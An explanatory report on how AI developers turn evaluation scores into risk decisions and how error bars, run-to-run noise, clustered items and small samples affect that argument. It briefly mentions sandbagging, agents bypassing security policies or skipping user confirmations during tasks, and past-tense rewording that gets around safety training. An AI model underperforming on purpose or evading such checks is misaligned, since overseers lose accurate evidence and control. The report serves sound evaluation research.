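# Uncertainty and Untested Assumptions in AI Risk Evidence

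## The evidence behind a claim that an AI risk is tolerable

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and use the results to decide whether the risks are low enough to go ahead. An evaluation is a structured test of a model's capabilities or behaviour. The tester gives the model questions, tasks or staged scenarios, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores its responses. Each question, task or scenario is an item, and each attempt at an item is a run. Two runs of the same model on the same item can produce different results. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed items and scoring, which lets people compare models.

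A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. A tolerable risk is one that a decision-maker accepts under stated conditions, without claiming that it is zero. Safety engineers define risk by the probability and severity of a harm. An evaluation yields only a score, so someone has to argue from that score to how likely and how severe the harm is.

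### What developers test, and what depends on it

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Other evaluations measure what it tends to do, such as whether it lies, ignores its instructions or helps with requests it should refuse. Developers also test the safeguards around a model, usually by having people or programs try to get past them.

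A test result applies to the version tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that share one underlying model. Fable is available to anyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted customers. Anthropic tests Mythos to measure the model's underlying ability and Fable to see what the public will encounter. For some tests it uses a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards.

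Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google fully assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before the model's first outside release. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has gained ability that could undermine the earlier case for release. Between full assessments, Google relies on "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next one. Outside testers often have little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. A voluntary standard for such work states that 20 or more are often necessary.

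Capability test results can affect how a company develops and deploys a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's tests could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was then unreleased. A model at that level can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Although OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do this, it suspended internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*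 (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models and a hold on the largest planned run of that kind. The company cited the Astra results and a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as its reasons.

### From outputs to a decision

In an invented example, a developer gives a model 200 hacking tasks, and the model solves 60. This 30% score is below the developer's alert level of 50%, so the developer concludes that the risk of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack is tolerable. Getting from the model's raw output to that conclusion takes six inferences, and each needs an assumption.

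The first assumption, made in scoring, is that the grader's mark captures what matters in the output. This assumption is weakest for agents, models that carry out long tasks by using tools, because graders often look only at the end result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent can score well while behaving dangerously along the way, for example by bypassing a security policy or skipping a confirmation that the user should have given.

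The next step is averaging, which turns 60 successes out of 200 tasks into a score of 30%. This assumes that the tasks fairly represent the ones that matter and deserve equal weight. A model that solves the 60 easiest tasks gets the same 30% as one that fails many easy tasks but solves the ten hardest, though an attacker would much prefer the second model. Reynolds (2026) warns more generally, in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, that an average can erase distinctions that a later step in the argument depends on.

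The developer then treats the 30% as a measure of the model's hacking ability. This assumes that the tasks test that ability and not something narrower. In Reynolds's example, success on a set of legal questions could show "general legal reasoning" or only skill at "answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied". Both descriptions fit every item in the test, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that needs fresh research. Treating a score as a measure of ability also assumes good elicitation, meaning enough effort to draw out all the model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have.

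Next, the ability has to carry over to behaviour in real use, and there is much evidence that it may not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and performance in the world, and attributes it to three limitations. First, many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they claim to measure. A multiple-choice format, for example, lets models reach right answers by shortcuts. Second, benchmark scores do not reliably predict what happens with real users. In one study the report cites, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable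 models. Third, testers cannot foresee every way a model will fail. For example, rewording a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get around safety training.

Shortcuts inflate a model's test score, so the model may look more dangerous than it is. Models can also underperform in tests, which makes them look safer than they are. Experimenters have observed this and call it sandbagging. Test results still have some value despite these errors. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the test setting. But he also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

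Suppose the developer does know how the model will behave in use. It must still turn behaviour into a probability and severity of harm, which assumes knowledge of who will use the model, how often, against what defences and with what consequences. Safety benchmarks offer little help. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues propose a modest correction that brings in how common a kind of request is:

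adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

If a model refuses 95% of requests in each of two harmful categories, it gets the same benchmark score for both. But if one category makes up 1 in 1,000 real requests and the other 1 in 100,000, the model would answer harmful requests in the first category a hundred times as often, at 5 per 100,000 total requests compared with 5 per 10 million. These adjusted frequencies still don't measure injuries, because one answer to a capable attacker may matter more than thousands of answers to curious users.

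The last step compares the estimate with a limit, which assumes that a well-founded limit exists in the same units. Other industries have such limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does define severe harm in numbers, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident, but its published risk tiers describe what a model can do or help someone do.

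Checking each step separately is not enough either. Reynolds argues that steps can be sound individually but fail to connect, because one study may measure something different from what the next study starts from. For example, a benchmark may test a bare model while a field study tests a product with search tools and human reviewers. Both results can be right, but the benchmark may still add nothing to the field study. Reynolds recalls that sellers of legal research software advertised that its design prevented invented answers, but a later evaluation found such errors on more than 17% of queries.

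### Chance, systematic error and relevance

People use the one word "uncertainty" for three different troubles with a test result, and the remedy for one does nothing for the others.

Chance variation is the scatter that appears when someone repeats a measurement. A commuter who times the trip to work on three mornings might get 31, 38 and 34 minutes. An average over fifty mornings would be much steadier. In an evaluation, the scatter comes from runs that end differently and from which items the tester happened to pick. More runs and more items reduce its effect on the average, and an error bar shows how much uncertainty from chance remains.

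Systematic error pushes every measurement in the same direction, so taking more measurements doesn't remove it. If a model solves 40% of a certain kind of task but the grader misses one success in ten, the measured rate will settle at 36%, however many tasks the developer adds. If the alert level is 38%, adding tasks narrows the error bar around 36% and makes the developer more confident that the model is below the alert level when it is actually above it. To fix this, the developer needs to find the fault, by checking the grader against careful human marking or by testing again with better tools.

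Even a precise and unbiased measurement can leave doubt about its relevance to the risk. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated (scores were too near the top to tell models apart) and partly because the targets were simulated people. A larger sample of simulated people would not have shown how real people respond.

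Whether a flaw in the evidence counts as systematic error or irrelevance depends on the claim. A score from one attempt per task may be exactly right for single attempts, but it is too low as an estimate of what a patient attacker could achieve with a hundred. So a developer has to say what claim a score is meant to support before anyone can say what is wrong with it. Even random error, the easiest of the three to report, is often left out. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically give a single figure with no uncertainty interval.

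### Below the threshold

Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the company's capability levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". Google's stated reason is that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. This argument is reasonable, but a low score supports only part of it. The argument also depends on Google having thought of the right scenarios and set the levels low enough, and on the model not gaining those abilities from better tools before the next assessment. Scores on the existing tests can't show whether the list of scenarios is complete.

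Ziosi and colleagues write that capability evaluations "alone cannot express risk", because they measure what a model can do and leave out much of what determines harm. For example, a model with the same hacking score poses a different risk on a closed company network than when anyone can download it for free. Risk also changes when attackers become better organised or hospitals repair their software, and running the benchmark again would not reveal those changes.

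Crossing a threshold does not make a risk intolerable either. Anthropic judged that its new model, Fable 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and released it with safeguards against that use. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the next level, at which a model could stand in for rare experts. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty, not because a score had crossed a threshold.

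OpenAI builds some of this doubt into its procedure by treating the ability shown in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. It also says that some evaluations can help rule out a new capability level. To rule out a level from a lower bound, a developer must also argue that achievable ability does not exceed tested ability by enough to reach the threshold. A safety margin, a distance kept from the threshold to allow for error, can supply part of that argument, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave such margins out.

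A search that finds no dangerous flaws is even weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that such a result does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the testers had little access or few resources. They also find no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. An outsider who learns that a model scored below a threshold therefore has only one piece of evidence about the model, and must trust the developer for much of the rest of the argument.

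## Run-to-run variation and the error bar on a score

Averaging repeated runs reduces the variation between runs but not the variation from the tester's choice of items, which is often larger. The right size for an error bar therefore depends on where the variation comes from.

### Why one model gives different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A higher "temperature" setting gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token.

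A model at temperature zero often gives different outputs for the same prompt, although it should repeat itself exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ in the last digits from a + (b + c). This usually doesn't affect the output. But when two tokens are almost tied, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text can diverge from there. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why identical requests get different rounding. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and a change in batch size can make the chip group its additions differently, so the output can depend on who else is using the server. Engineers can remove this effect, but doing so makes the model run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference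 in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines had reported.

Small differences grow when the model is an agent, because each action changes what it sees next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran six agents on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times at each of two temperature settings, for 60,000 attempts in total. The same agent's score at the same setting could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this variation. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and went on to different solutions. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one agent scored 0 points on a task in one run and 19 out of 28 in another.

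The agent's computing environment can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of coding tasks, under six different limits on computing resources. The model's success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with the recommended limits strictly enforced. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes, and the score stayed within the noise. Beyond that, the agent began to solve tasks by methods that tight limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

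A tight memory limit causes a systematic error, which does not show up in the scatter between runs. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but had not measured the effect. Ortin (2026) notes in *SafeLLM4SE* that a provider can update a model or its servers without changing the model's name, so two tests a month apart may compare two different systems.

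Graders also add variation, especially when the grader is a language model. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran a model that judges which of two answers is better. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point. An average can stay stable with a grader like this, but a developer who used single verdicts to pick out, for instance, the conversations in which a model behaved dangerously would get a rather different list each time.

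Rerunning a grader does not reduce its biases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge model agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different judge models agreed with each other only 76% of the time, so the choice of judge can distort a score more than the judge's inconsistency does. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 11 models as essay markers and found that each had its own degree of harshness or leniency. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero removed much of the scatter but moved average severity by no more than 9 points on a scale of 1,000. Graders with fixed rules have the same problem. In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) let their scoring program ignore formatting marks and visible reasoning around an answer, and the number of passes on the same set of physics-software outputs rose from 2 to 11 out of 85.

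### Deriving the error bar

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, set out the approach that most later work on the subject builds on. The paper treats the items in a test as if they were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen pool of similar items. The test score is then an estimate of the score the model would get on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical distance between the two.

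Let n be the number of items, K the number of runs on each item, and p_i the chance that the model succeeds on item i in any one run. A run scores 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. The variance of that score, meaning its average squared distance from its mean, is p_i(1 − p_i). The variance is largest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Averaging the scores from K independent runs divides the variance by K.

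Items also differ in difficulty, and Var(p_i) measures how widely the success chances vary across the pool. Someone who picks an item at random and runs it K times will get a result that varies for both reasons. By a standard theorem, the law of total variance, the two variances simply add. Averaging over n independently chosen items then divides the sum by n:

squared standard error = [Var(p_i) + mean of p_i(1 − p_i)/K] / n

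The standard error is the square root of this, and the 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either side of the average.

K appears only in the part for run-to-run scatter. With unlimited runs, the tester would know p_i exactly for every item on the test, but not for the items left in the pool. A hundred attempts at a task the model can't solve do not show how many such tasks the pool contains. Adding items reduces both parts, because n divides the whole expression.

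To calculate the standard error without knowing any p_i, a tester can average the K runs on each item, take the standard deviation of those n averages, and divide by √n. The result includes both sources of variation, but separating them takes at least two runs per item.

### What repetition can buy

The benefit of repeated runs depends on how the success chances p_i vary across items. In an idealised case from Miller, they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Var(p_i) is 1/12 and the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) is 1/6. Compared with one run per item, two runs then cut the squared standard error by a third, six runs cut it by five ninths, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds.

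Real benchmarks may offer much less. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the prompt and five runs each, for a total of 15,840 runs. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, which left little scatter for repetition to remove. They calculate the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the squared standard error:

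ceiling = 1 + mean of p_i(1 − p_i) / Var(p_i)

The median ceiling was 1.34. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the 95% interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that varied most. These figures come from one benchmark at a fairly low temperature, with single answers and no agents. A test with more tasks of medium difficulty would have a higher ceiling.

Repeated runs can even make an error bar worse if the tester treats them as independent evidence. Zhou and colleagues had 495 runs for each model and prompt. Treating these as 495 separate results gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, because five runs on one problem tend to agree. It is also about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about the 99 problems alone. The shortfall for new problems follows from the correlation ρ between runs on the same problem:

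understatement of the squared standard error = 1 + (K − 1)ρ

The median correlation was 0.744, so with five runs the factor is almost 4 and the interval is half its proper width. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

Repeating runs can still be worthwhile when new problems are expensive. Zhou and colleagues put the threshold on this benchmark at an estimated cost of about 3.5 runs per new verified problem. Tasks in tests for dangerous capabilities probably cost well over that when experts have to write and check each one. Two or three runs were also enough to estimate how much of the variation came from differences between runs and how much from the choice of problems, which a single run can't show.

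Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce run-to-run variation. Suppose a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below becomes 0. The run-to-run variance of 1/6 disappears, but the variance between questions, Var(p_i), triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total was already 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, so the tester gains nothing on a single run and can no longer reduce the variance by averaging repeated runs. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero, so a developer who tested it only at zero would have missed about a third of its ability.

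Repeated runs show how stable a model is, as well as making its score more precise. Ortin separates a model's stability from the precision of an estimate, since more runs improve the precision but don't make the model more stable. Consider two models that both average 42% on 100 tasks. One solves the same 42 tasks every time and never solves the others. The other has a 42% chance of solving each task. After one run per task, both have a standard error of 4.9 points. Four more runs on each task would leave the first model's standard error unchanged and reduce the second's to 2.2 points. The models also pose different risks, because an attacker who can keep retrying would eventually complete every task with the second model.

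A research group at Princeton measured this kind of steadiness directly. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), addressed to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with over 500 benchmark runs and twelve metrics of reliability. The metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, the model's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those failures. For consistency of outcomes, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a formula that is a rescaled version of the run-to-run scatter:

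outcome consistency = mean of (2p_i − 1)² = 1 − 4 × mean of p_i(1 − p_i)

It equals 1 when every task always ends the same way and 0 when every task is a coin toss.

Rabanser and colleagues extended the study to 15 models. They ran each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially while overall reliability improved only a little. Many models handled broken tools well but did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The evidence is fairly narrow, with two benchmarks and one set of agent software for each, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in use. Even so, the results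 show that higher average accuracy does not guarantee more consistent behaviour.

The Princeton group points out in its comment to NIST that a developer can find the tasks an agent always fails on and add protection there, but has no fixed set of tasks to protect if the agent fails on different ones each time.

### These items, or items like them

Miller's imagined pool isn't always the right target. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving-theory test with public questions, where only performance on those questions counts. In most evaluations, though, the questions stand in for a wider ability. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, published by NIST in February 2026) calls performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on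 all potential similar questions "generalized accuracy".

The best estimate of both is usually about the same number, the plain average. The intervals differ because a fixed benchmark has no sampling of items. The Var(p_i) part drops out, leaving:

squared standard error for the fixed benchmark = mean of p_i(1 − p_i) / (nK)

Repeating the test enough times can bring the standard error for a fixed set of questions as close to zero as the tester likes. The standard error for the wider population of similar questions cannot fall below √(Var(p_i)/n), however many times the test is run, where n is the number of questions and p_i is the model's chance of answering question i correctly. In NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the publication, some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed questions of GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, but not on the wider population of such questions.

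Testers can make an error bar too wide or too narrow. Dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n gives a valid error bar for performance on similar questions, but it is too wide for the fixed benchmark. A tester who runs the whole benchmark ten times and reports the spread of the ten totals gets roughly the right error bar for that benchmark, but it is too narrow for any broader claim. One of Bjarnason's agents, for instance, averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. A single pass at that level has a standard error of about 2.1 points when used to measure ability on similar tasks.

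Keller and colleagues also recommend a technique that is common in other fields and rare in AI testing, the generalised linear mixed model. Instead of averaging scores, the analyst fits an equation for the chance P of success on each item. In its simplest form it reads:

log[P / (1 − P)] = ability of the model + easiness of the item

The analyst assumes that the items' easiness follows a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. When the equation fit the data, the estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages and the intervals were narrower.

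The fitted equation also estimates each question's difficulty and separates variation between questions from variation between runs on the same question. On GPQA-Diamond, difficulty for the models bore little relation to the difficulty the question writers had assigned, so either people and models struggle with different things or the writers' labels are poor. Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard had nearly the same average score, about 83%. On the task about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the task about whether arguments are logically valid, they were less consistent on each question, and their scores differed less between questions. Repeated runs would therefore narrow the error bar more on the logic task.

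The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions. The simple form above assumes that a more able model gains the same amount on every item, measured on the logarithmic scale, and that runs on an item are independent of each other once its easiness is known. It also assumes that the easiness of items follows a bell curve, which would not hold for a benchmark with one cluster of routine tasks and another of nearly impossible ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, illustrates how much the choice of method can affect a result. On factual correctness, a comparison of averages for each paper found a barely significant difference between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human reviewer (p = 0.046), while a mixed model of the individual comments found much stronger evidence of a difference (p < 0.001). Analysts can check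 some of these assumptions against the data, and readers should want to see those checks before relying on the smaller error bar.

No method can make the items a random sample if they were not randomly chosen. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems from a website and admit that treating them as a draw from a wider population is an idealisation. Developers who write their own hacking tasks have the same problem, so their interval applies only to the kinds of task they thought to write.

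### Items that come in families

The formula for the standard error also assumes that the items are independent, but benchmark items often aren't. Some benchmarks include several questions about one passage, and others repeat one question in ten languages. A set of hacking tasks might contain five variations on the same software flaw. A model that knows the flaw will probably solve most of the five, so the tester learns less from them than from five independent tasks.

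Miller borrows the remedy, clustered standard errors, from social science. For every pair of items in the same family, the tester multiplies together their differences from the overall average. These products are mostly positive if items in a family tend to be above or below average together. The tester adds up the products, counting each pair in both orders, divides the sum by n², and adds the result to the squared standard error. If every family has m items and any two items in a family have correlation ρ, this multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the same factor that applies to repeated runs on one problem.

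The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error for an Anthropic model roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, a mathematics test of 250 questions, each asked in ten languages, it nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only a tenth. The size of the correction depends on both the number of families and how closely the questions within each family resemble each other.

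### Comparing two models and planning the test

Developers often need to know whether a new model is more capable than the last one. Google's decision on whether to repeat a full assessment, for example, turns on a later version's gains. The crude method is to take each model's score with its own error bar and combine the two. It wastes information if both models took the same test, because tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Miller recommends subtracting the scores item by item and calculating the standard error of the differences:

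Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the two models score high and low on the same items. Pairing removes this shared variation in item difficulty from the comparison without requiring extra runs.

In Wang's analysis of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the crude method can't detect a difference smaller than about 11 points between two models that score around 50%. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that once the scores are paired, run-to-run scatter usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. In one comparison of two versions of a model during training, the noise from the questions was about a sixth of the noise from the runs.

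Zhou and colleagues found that repeating runs adds little precision to a single model's score, where differences in question difficulty dominate. A paired comparison cancels most of those differences, so most of the remaining variation is run-to-run scatter, which repeated runs reduce. Developers should therefore repeat runs more readily when comparing a new model with an old one than when measuring how good the new model is.

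The same quantities tell a tester how large a test to build. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect, ω² is the variance across items in the gap between the two models' success chances, and each σ² is the mean run-to-run variance of one model, divided by its number of runs. The z values are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

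Miller's example assumes no run-to-run scatter and an ω² of 1/9, and detecting a difference of 3 points then takes 969 items. (Miller mistakenly pairs that ω² with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. His formula gives 1/12 for that correlation, which would require about 727 items.) The formula also gives the smallest difference that a test of fixed size can detect. With 198 items and considerable scatter, running each item ten times instead of once lowers that difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Many tests of dangerous capabilities have far fewer than 969 items, and the formulas become unreliable when there are very few.

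### One score, three error bars

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 hacking tasks, runs each five times and gets an average of 42%. The alert level is 50%. The developer estimates from the repeated runs that Var(p_i) is 0.14 and the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.1036.

If the claim is only about these 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.1036/500) = 0.0144, or 1.4 points. If it is about similar tasks, the standard error also includes the spread in difficulty and is √[(0.14 + 0.1036/5)/100] = 0.0401, or 4.0 points. If the tasks also come in 20 families of five, and the average scores of tasks in the same family have a correlation of 0.3, the squared standard error grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error therefore grows by a factor of √2.2, to about 5.9 points.

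| What the 42% describes | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 tasks | 1.4 points | 39% to 45% |
| Similar tasks, all independent | 4.0 points | 34% to just under 50% |
| Similar tasks in families of five | 5.9 points | 30% to 54% |

The developer can be confident that the model's success rate on these tasks is below 50%. For similar independent tasks, the upper end of the interval is only about 0.1 percentage points below the alert level. If the tasks come in families, the data are compatible with a rate above the alert level. All three statements come from the same 500 runs and the same average, so a report that gives only "42%, below the threshold" doesn't show which one the developer means.

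More runs of the same tasks would not be enough to support the claim about similar tasks. The standard error for that claim would have been 4.9 points with one run per task. It is 4.0 with five runs and would be 3.7 with an unlimited number. If the developer had instead used the 500 runs on 500 independent tasks, the standard error would have been 2.2 points and the interval would have ended at about 46%.

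The intervals also don't account for any systematic error. If a memory limit had lowered the model's score by 6 points, as in the most extreme of Anthropic's comparisons, the true average would be 48%, and even the interval for these 100 tasks would extend above 50%.

The developer could have foreseen the problem. If the model's true rate on similar tasks is 42%, a test with 100 independent tasks and five runs each has only about an even chance of producing an interval entirely below 50%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 200 tasks, or about 430 if the tasks come in families of five with the same correlation.

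## Small samples, repeated attempts and rare failures

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Specialised tests often have too few items for the theorem to apply. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives three examples: a mathematics contest with 15 problems, a benchmark of 75 machine-learning competitions, and a set of about 300 expert-written mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Such tests are small because they are expensive to make. One set of 510 annotated legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

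### Intervals for small tests

When a tester runs each item once and scores it pass or fail, the standard error reduces to √[r(1 − r)/n], where r is the observed success rate and n is the number of items. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, r and the standard error are both zero. The 95% confidence interval then runs from 0% to 0%, even though 20 failures don't prove that the model can never succeed. One success in 20 gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, which includes impossible negative success rates.

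Bowyer and colleagues used simulated tests to check how often such intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). The 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time in tests with 100 items, and less often in smaller tests.

The 92.5% figure is an average over all true rates, so it understates the problem for rare events. If a model's true success rate is 1%, a test of 100 items has a 37% chance of recording no successes, in which case the interval has zero width. A "95%" interval would therefore contain the true rate only about 63% of the time.

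The bootstrap, a popular alternative, draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much their averages vary. It can't help here, because every sample drawn from 20 failures is also all failures, so the averages don't vary. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests of 15 to 100 items and found that bootstrap intervals were almost always too narrow.

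Better methods have existed for decades. The Wilson interval drops the assumption that the observed rate gives the right standard error. It keeps every true rate p that lies close enough to r, judged by the standard error that p itself would imply:

(r − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n

The two ends of the interval are the solutions of this quadratic. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval uses the binomial distribution directly and excludes a rate only if, at that rate, a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have less than a 2.5% chance. This guarantees at least 95% coverage but usually makes the interval wider.

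A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each success rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, then after s successes in n items the plausibility follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends this approach to repeated runs and graded scores.

| Method | 0 successes in 20 | 1 success in 20 |
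|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Exact | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

The three better methods give nearly the same result, and under all of them a developer with an alert level of 10% could not rule out that rate after 20 straight failures. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval, and Arawjo also chose Wilson for a single pass/fail average. The best method for comparing two models on the same items is less settled. Bowyer and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method, but in Arawjo's simulations the Bonett-Price method, an adjusted normal interval, had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster.

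### Sharing information between small tests

None of the intervals in the table accounts for groups of related items. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of such items, the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends also gave poor coverage on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that modeled the groups had the right coverage at every test size.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package based on this approach, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. The package is designed for evaluations with fewer than about 20 results, which are common with agents because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

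The simplest version is a Bayesian form of the mixed model that Keller and colleagues recommend, applied to groups of items. The analyst treats the groups' success rates, on the same logarithmic scale, as draws from one bell curve and estimates the curve's centre and width from all the data together. A group with thousands of results keeps an estimate close to its own average, while the estimate for a group with only five moves towards the others. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

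Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items and estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. A plain average would be about 78%, because reasoning items outnumber coding items by about five to one. Their hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains' rates. The right figure depends on whether the claim is about the items or the domains.

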